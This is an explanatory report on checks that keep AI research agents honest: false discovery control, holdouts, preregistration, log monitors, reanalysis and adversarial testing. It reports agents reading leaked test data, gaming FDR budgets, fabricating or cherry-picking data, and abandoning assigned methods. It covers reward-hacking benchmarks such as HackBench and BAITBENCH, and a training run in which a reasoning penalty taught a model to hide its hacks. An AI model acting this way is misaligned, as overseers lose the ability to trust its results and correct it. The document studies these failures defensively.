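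αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋ₛ

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the times s of earlier discoveries. The γs are fixed weights that add up to at most 1 and shrink with time, so recent discoveries count most.

Sargsyan's illustration has a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005. The first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009, which is below its threshold of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery. This discovery raises the threshold for the second hypothesis to 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary test but fails this one.

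In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, a fixed threshold of 0.05 produced about 128 true discoveries and 90 false ones, a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD cut this rate to 1.1%, with fewer than one false discovery, but it made only about 58 true discoveries, so the share of true effects found fell from 64% to 29%. The target rate was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, SAFFRON, which counts large p-values to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses are false and adjusts its thresholds accordingly.

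#### Leaked data and missing tests

No budget can correct a p-value that was wrong to begin with, for example because test data leaked into training. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the test data were and offered a reward only for accuracy on them. Every working program the model wrote read the test data. A poorly chosen statistical test also produces wrong p-values. On a small wine dataset, one common test treated 30 overlapping samples as independent and gave three discoveries with p-values below 0.0001, while a valid test on separate data gave none.

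The guarantee fails when an agent runs unlogged tests, because the budget doesn't count them. Suppose the current threshold is 0.00247, and an agent privately runs 100 independent analyses of a false hypothesis and submits only the best. That submission has a 22% chance of passing, but the budget counts it as a single test with a 0.25% chance. Sargsyan's framework updates the budget automatically whenever the agent tests a hypothesis through it, and gives each hypothesis its own test data. Using separate data keeps earlier results from influencing later tests, but leaves less data for each test.

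#### Many e-values at once

When hypotheses share data, their p-values are rarely independent. e-BH still works because it uses e-values. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, it reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them are at least K/(kα). With 100 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, but ten discoveries need only at least 100 each.

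Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried this in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, using LLM agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as an image generator that draws too many cats of one colour. When the agents relied on their own judgement, an estimated 40% to nearly all of the patterns they reported were false, based on fresh tests. Adding e-BH brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries.

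Part of the problem is that e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses to be set in advance and penalises the agent for any it doesn't use. Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, a method that counts only the hypotheses tested. The main version shows the agent only a rough category for the evidence so far, and never the outputs of the model the agent is studying, to keep the count from depending too closely on the results. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

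An agent can still game false discovery control by padding its claims with obvious truths. Suppose it fills 90 of its 100 places with truths that have enormous e-values. The next claim then needs an e-value of only 11 instead of 1,000. The overall share of false findings stays below the target, but the false ones may be concentrated among the few claims anyone cares about. LORD has the same weakness, since easy discoveries replenish the budget for doubtful ones. A developer could prevent this by controlling the rate separately for novel claims and having someone other than the agent decide which claims are novel.

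### Where the incentives can still fail

All these guarantees apply only to data that the agent really collected and reported in full. In the exam example, an agent that invents 20 wins receives $837 for its dollar. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) leaves falsified data out of its model because drug companies would risk legal penalties and damage to their reputations, but an AI agent faces neither. Cherry-picking is just as damaging. Ramdas and Wang warn that if someone reports only the best of several batches, no method, including e-values, can correct for it using only the reported data.

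The charge is also less straightforward for an AI agent than for a company, because it is just a number the developer subtracts from the reward. It deters false claims only if the agent may decline to test and receive zero. If every training episode requires a claim, the developer subtracts the same charge from every score, so the charge doesn't change which outputs training favours. The agent would still learn to prefer claims with higher expected e-values, but it would never learn to decline to test.

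A badly chosen null hypothesis can make a trivial or mistaken claim profitable. Suppose a new training method wins 51% of contested questions, an improvement too small to matter. An agent that bets on exactly 51% against the null hypothesis of no difference would earn about $55 on average from 10,000 questions. The developer could avoid this by using the null hypothesis that the method wins at most 55%. A harder case is a model that wins because the exam questions were in its training data, since the evidence against "no difference" is real but the agent's explanation of it is wrong.

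Strict thresholds can also deter agents from testing true claims when the tests are expensive. Suppose an experiment costs $400, the prize is $1,000, and a true claim passes 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. The agent expects to gain $400. If the developer applies the 0.001 threshold that suited $1 analyses, the same claim might pass only 27% of the time, and the agent would expect to lose about $130. Hossain and colleagues find this effect in a model where companies choose the size of their trials, and give the example of drugs for rare diseases, which bring in little revenue relative to their cost. An agent that dislikes risk will leave even more true claims untested.

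Adjusting the threshold to the cost of each experiment would help, but the condition αR ≤ C would allow a false-positive rate of 40% in this case. This condition makes false claims unprofitable for the agent but doesn't necessarily make them rare, so the developer would need a separate limit on errors.

The strength of the evidence also does not measure importance, so an agent could earn a steady income by confirming what everyone already believes. Developers could offer larger prizes for claims that reviewers judge important before the test. The condition would then require stronger evidence for those claims. If the prize rises from $1,000 to $100,000 and an analysis still costs $1, the threshold has to fall from 0.001 to 0.00001.

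## Checks outside the agent's control

Rewards for forecasts or evidence fail if the agent invents its data or hides most of its tests. Catching this requires a check that the agent can't influence. A check's independence depends on who holds the data, who runs the test, and whether the checker makes the same errors as the agent.

Suppose an agent reports that a new bus lane shortened journeys. If it reruns its own script on its own data, it will repeat almost any mistake it made. If the city's transport office runs the script on next month's journeys, the agent controls neither the data nor the test. But if the script counts cancelled buses as arriving on time, the office's result will contain the same error.

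| Check | Who holds the data | Who runs the test | Errors the checker may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | The developer | A fixed scoring program | Flaws in data from the same source |
| Preregistration for a future model | Nobody, until the model exists | Whoever runs the new model | Biases common to language models |
| Log audit | The system that recorded the run | A monitor, usually an LLM | Blind spots of similar models |
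| Reanalysis by another agent | The developer, who copies the original data | The second agent | Flaws in the data, and habits from similar training |
| Search for failures | Usually the first agent | Ideally a second agent | The same as for reanalysis |
| Replication with new data | An outside team | An outside team | Misconceptions common to the field |

### Holdouts and how they wear out

A holdout is data kept from the agent until its analysis is fixed. It catches patterns that arose by chance in the data the agent searched. But it becomes less reliable with use, because every score gives the agent some information about the hidden answers.

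Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so no method can be expected to score above 50%. An agent submits 101 sets of random guesses and sees a score for each. The best set will typically score about 56%. The agent can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 101. Each set now agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not, and combining these small advantages raises the score to about 64%, although the vote would still be right only half the time on new questions.

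A training reward computed on a holdout reveals information about the holdout in the same way. Si and colleagues scored more than ten thousand proposals in their mathematics run, so a holdout used for those scores would have become part of the training data.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in Science as a remedy. The agent has its own training data but can query the holdout only through a program. When the agent asks about a pattern, the program measures it in both datasets. If the two figures roughly agree, the program returns the training figure, which the agent could have computed itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the holdout needs replacing. In the guessing example, nearly all the sets would score close to 50% on both datasets,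 so the agent would learn almost nothing about the hidden answers. A reusable holdout can answer far more questions than an ordinary one if few of the answers reveal overfitting, but an agent that overfits constantly will still exhaust it.

The simplest policy is to use the holdout once. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) had Claude Code look for better ways to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth. The agent was allowed to edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version on forecasts for 2000 to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the winning methods on them.

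During the search, the three methods' errors were 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the new data, the first two methods' errors were still about 5% and 19% smaller, but the third's was 9% larger. The third had looked better than the first during the search, so ranking the methods by search scores alone would have put those two in the wrong order. With only 36 quarters of new data, neither of the two remaining improvements was statistically significant.

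Shin points out that a model's training data can include information about the holdout even when the agent's files don't. Claude's training data probably covered the pandemic recession, which fell in the holdout period. The first two methods also did well when Shin left out 2020, but the training data may have covered other years too.

The log showed that the agent had changed the task. Its instructions included "Do not try to combine with other methods", but also encouragement to try radical approaches if progress stalled. In the most successful search, the agent abandoned the method it was supposed to tune and built a different one. No holdout could have revealed this, because the new method did forecast better.

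#### Exploits that a holdout misses

A held-out score can expose some kinds of cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses the gap between an agent's public score and its held-out score to tell whether a gain is real. Telling agents not to cheat lowered the rate of hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average and left it above 50%.

Other exploits raise the held-out score as well. In one contest, agents were supposed to train a basic language model, but some submitted a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Such a model would do well on any fresh test, even though the agent hadn't trained it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests added little to an LLM judge for detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. The judge was highly effective at catching clear cases, such as a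 program with the expected answers written into it.

### Preregistration when an analysis takes seconds

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. An agent that already has a dataset can run a hundred analyses and register the one with the smallest p-value as its plan. The timestamp shows that the plan predates the paper, but not that it predates the result. Journals face the same problem with registered reports on existing data. A developer can prevent this with an agent by keeping the outcomes on a separate server until the agent has submitted its plan.

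Locking away the outcomes doesn't work if an LLM produces them. An agent that uses an LLM to mark speeches as hostile can generate the labels in advance with any available model. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the analysis before the model it will use is released. The researcher settles the prompt, settings and statistical test on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. The final analysis uses the first qualifying model released afterwards. The idea is that a prompt tuned to one model's quirks will often not have the same effect on the next.

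Thomas and colleagues tested this on two claims they knew to be false. One was that AI had written some peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. The other was that people ate less on the second of two days, though nothing had changed between the days. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories.

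Of the successful hacks, 73.9% on the first task and 72.7% on the second failed on the next model. The share stayed at 60% or more when a hypothetical cheater strategically chose which combination to register, and at 50% or more when only one company's models qualified. The team then registered its own experiment in March 2026. The first qualifying model after that was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

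The 3-point thresholds make these results harder to interpret. The second task had 100 pairs of days, and random answers would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A hack that succeeded by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. Language models don't answer at random, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the 72.7% figure measures how often a small shift disappears, and a statistically significant result would have required 59%.

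About a quarter of the hacks also carried over, far more than the 5% of false findings that pass an ordinary test on independent data. One likely reason is that language models share biases. Under the protocol, an agent could still select the speeches that give the result it wants from every model. It could also register twenty plans and report one, unless the registry makes all of them visible.

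### Finding exploits in long logs

An execution log is the full record of the commands, code and outputs an agent produced. It can reveal problems that a holdout or a registered plan would miss, such as a swapped model or unreported tests. Luo and colleagues found that an auditor with logs and code does much better than one with only the paper. But logs are long, and an exploit may take only one command, so an auditor could still miss it.

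*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a test from Meta of how well language models find exploits in the logs of research agents. It has 169 logs of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In 41 of them, the agent hacked its reward without being told to. Such cases were too rare and too similar to fill a benchmark, so the team made the other 128 logs by having an LLM insert a hack into an honest run and adjust the later outputs to match. Two other models checked each insertion, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. In one example, an agent speeds up a language model by returning dummy text whenever the model is being benchmarked.

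The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The monitor reads the log and flags the commands it classifies as hacks. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are hacks, and recall is the share of hacking commands that the monitor flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
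| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

If a log has one hacked command and the monitor lists two commands, including the hacked one, its F1 is 67. A monitor with an average F1 of 65 could therefore still be useful to a person who checks the listed commands. It is much less useful for applying automatic penalties, because it would miss about a quarter of the hacked commands, and about 30% of the commands it listed would not be hacked.

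Every log in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm on an honest run. This matters because most runs may be honest. The natural hacks may also be easier to find than average, because the benchmark includes only those that an LLM had picked out for people to check.

Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, whereas *BAITBENCH* found that such instructions helped little. The difference may arise because *BAITBENCH* plants shortcuts that give agents an easy exploit.

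Checks made only at the start or end of a run can miss reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking. The agents usually did legitimate work first, so neither scanning the environment at the start nor checking the final answer would have caught the exploit. Ordinary records also rarely showed whether an attempted exploit had affected the reward. *BenchShield* therefore recommends recording what reaches the scoring system during the run. The recording software has to be outside the agent's control.

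### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only an agent's actions and outputs, even when the monitor is a weaker model. For example, an agent might write that it plans to copy the expected answers before it runs a command that looks harmless.

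An agent that loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without writing about it, which is often easier than not taking it. Google reported an example in October 2026, from a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

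Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased in proportion to the signs of them, reaching 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted only the mentions would have seen a 10% fall, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is a single small run that Google says wasn't part of any production model, but *CoT Monitoring* reported a similar pattern. A light penalty based on the agent's reasoning improved its behaviour, while heavier training taught agents to cheat without writing about it.

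Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains the policy. The developer of a discovery agent can base penalties on its commands and outputs, and use its reasoning only to find out what went wrong. Discarding every run in which the agent admits to a hack in its reasoning, then training on the rest, would bring back much of the same pressure on the reasoning.

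### Reanalysis by other agents

A second agent can repeat a study's analysis on the original data. Researchers call this reproduction, as opposed to replication with new data. Reproduction can catch coding errors and invented numbers, but usually not chance patterns.

Agents are now good at rerunning published code. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested agents on 221 tasks based on 54 social science papers. Claude Code got 93.4% right. Codex got 62.1%, partly because it often couldn't get the code to run. Most of the tasks used results that people had already reproduced, so the agents would probably do worse on an ordinary paper.

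Ten of the tasks were impossible because the data were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Without the published paper, both agents always did. With it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes copied the published number. When the team also added a confirmatory prompt, which told the agents to look for defensible approaches that came closest to the paper's results, Codex fell further, to 60%, while Claude Code scored 70%. The prompt therefore seems to have lowered Codex's accuracy, while for Claude Code, seeing the paper seems to have been enough to cause the drop. These figures are rough because there were only ten tasks, with three runs of each.

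In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues hid papers' results from the agent that had to reproduce them. In earlier versions where agents could see the results, they often copied them. One model extracted a description of the methods from each of 48 papers and blanked out every number in the results tables. A separate agent, given only this description and the data, wrote new code to fill in the tables. Further checks looked for forbidden files and results typed in by hand.

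For the three best agents, more than 85% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Most of the errors came from papers that didn't describe their methods fully. Some failures therefore show that a paper's methods are described vaguely, which is useful to know but doesn't make its claim false. A p-hacked result can still pass, as with any check that repeats the reported analysis.

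A better test for selective analysis is to give the second agent the claim and let it choose its own methods. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, ran a similar test on 180 studies from SCORE. Claude Opus 4.7 had each paper's text and data and could make its own choices where the paper left them open. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of them. Its effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%, partly because some of the data came from later replications. These results barely changed when it saw only the abstract. Prompts encouraging support for the claim or scepticism also made little difference, with 4 percentage points between them on the effect-size measure.

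Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts on 82 studies. The model agreed with the original conclusion more often (95% against 83%), but this may be a weakness. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Even the abstract includes the conclusion, so the model may have followed the paper where the human analysts made their own choices. A reward for agreeing with such a replicator would favour claims that sound like published ones.

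### Searching for ways a claim could fail

A reanalysis that starts from the claim may miss the test that would have refuted it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents can quickly produce endless plausible analyses, while analyses that would have counted against a claim never get run or published. For claims that don't come from experiments, it proposes a falsification-first standard, under which agents should first search for ways a claim could fail instead of building the most persuasive case for it.

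For the bus lane, an agent could check whether journey times also fell on streets without a lane, or whether they were already falling before the lane opened. Either result would suggest another cause, such as fewer cars on the road. A holdout of next month's journeys might miss this, because there could still be fewer cars then.

The search for refutations needs a reward, and the obvious ones are easy to game. If the agent earns points when its claim survives, it will choose weak attacks. If a second agent earns points for refuting the claim, it can keep trying until something fails by chance. With a 5% error rate per attack, at least one of 20 independent attacks would wrongly refute a true claim 64% of the time. The developer could require both agents to agree beforehand on which failures would refute the claim, and reward an attack only if it also succeeds on data that the attacker hasn't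 seen.

### What the checks cost

A holdout reduces statistical power because only part of the data is used for the test. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect using all its data would have about a 51% chance using half. Waiting for new data avoids this loss but takes time, as does waiting for the next language model. The only significant drawback of registering a plan is losing the freedom to change it later.

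The median HackBench log is about as long as 180,000 words of prose, which would take a person roughly 12 hours to read at an ordinary pace. A language model can read it much faster, so it makes sense for a model to flag commands and a person to check the ones it flags.

Reanalysis has become much cheaper. A recent project needed 507 human analysts and several years to reanalyse 100 studies, whereas Miao and colleagues' agents did an analysis for about $1.68. Searching for failures should cost a similar amount per attempt. Replication with new data remains the most expensive check, because an agent can't speed up patients' recovery or crop growth.

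### A combined pipeline for an observational study

Suppose an agent has the medical records of several hundred thousand patients and looks for medicines that prevent diseases other than the ones they treat. As in the earlier p-hacking example, it ends up with about 40 true claims and 380 false ones. Of the false claims, 340 are chance patterns and 15 come from bugs or exploits in the code. The other 25 are confounded, meaning that the association is real but something else explains it. For example, people who take a cholesterol drug may take better care of their health in general.

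1. Before the search, the developer sets aside the records of some hospitals on a server that the agent can't reach. Software outside the agent's control logs every command.
2. A second agent, built on another company's model, attacks each claim. It might check whether people who take the cholesterol drug also have fewer car accidents, which the drug can't explain. The first agent can still repair its analysis at this stage.
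3. The first agent registers one analysis for each surviving claim, along with a forecast. The server runs them all on the hidden records and releases the results together, so that no result can influence another analysis.
4. A third agent, which can't see the results or the original code, writes new code for the claims that passed. A monitor flags suspicious commands in the logs, and a person checks them.

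We assume the attacks remove 60% of the confounded claims and 10% of all others. On the hidden records, real associations pass 80% of the time and chance patterns 2.5% of the time. Bugs always pass because the server runs the same code. The final step removes 80% of the bugs and exploits, and 10% of everything else.

| Claims remaining | True | Chance | Confounded | Bug or exploit | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
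| After the search | 40 | 340 | 25 | 15 | 10% |
| After the attacks | 36 | 306 | 10 | 14 | 10% |
| After the hidden records | 29 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 50% |
| After new code and log audit | 26 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 61% |

The hidden records make the largest difference. Without the attacks, the final share of true claims would be 50% instead of 61%, although the attacks seem to have no effect at first because confounded claims are a small part of the total. At $1.68 per session, one attack session for each of the 420 claims would cost about $700, and five independent reanalyses of each of the 58 claims that pass the hidden records would cost about $490.

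About four in ten of the final claims are still false. A stricter threshold on the hidden records would remove most of the chance patterns, along with some true claims. More analysis of the same kind of records would do little to identify the remaining confounded claims. That requires a randomised trial or some other source of evidence. The developer could run trials on a random sample of claims and take back rewards for those that fail.

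The reward should depend on the accuracy of the registered forecasts, so that the agent gains nothing by hiding a null result. If the developer trains the agent on these rewards, each new round needs records from new hospitals, because the earlier records will have influenced the agent's weights.

This works only if the agent can't read the hidden records. If it could, it could choose analyses that worked on both sets of records, and nearly all its chance patterns would pass. About 10% of the final claims would then be true, the same share as before any checks. The server has to enforce the separation, because an instruction not to look would be weak protection. Such instructions helped little in *BAITBENCH*.
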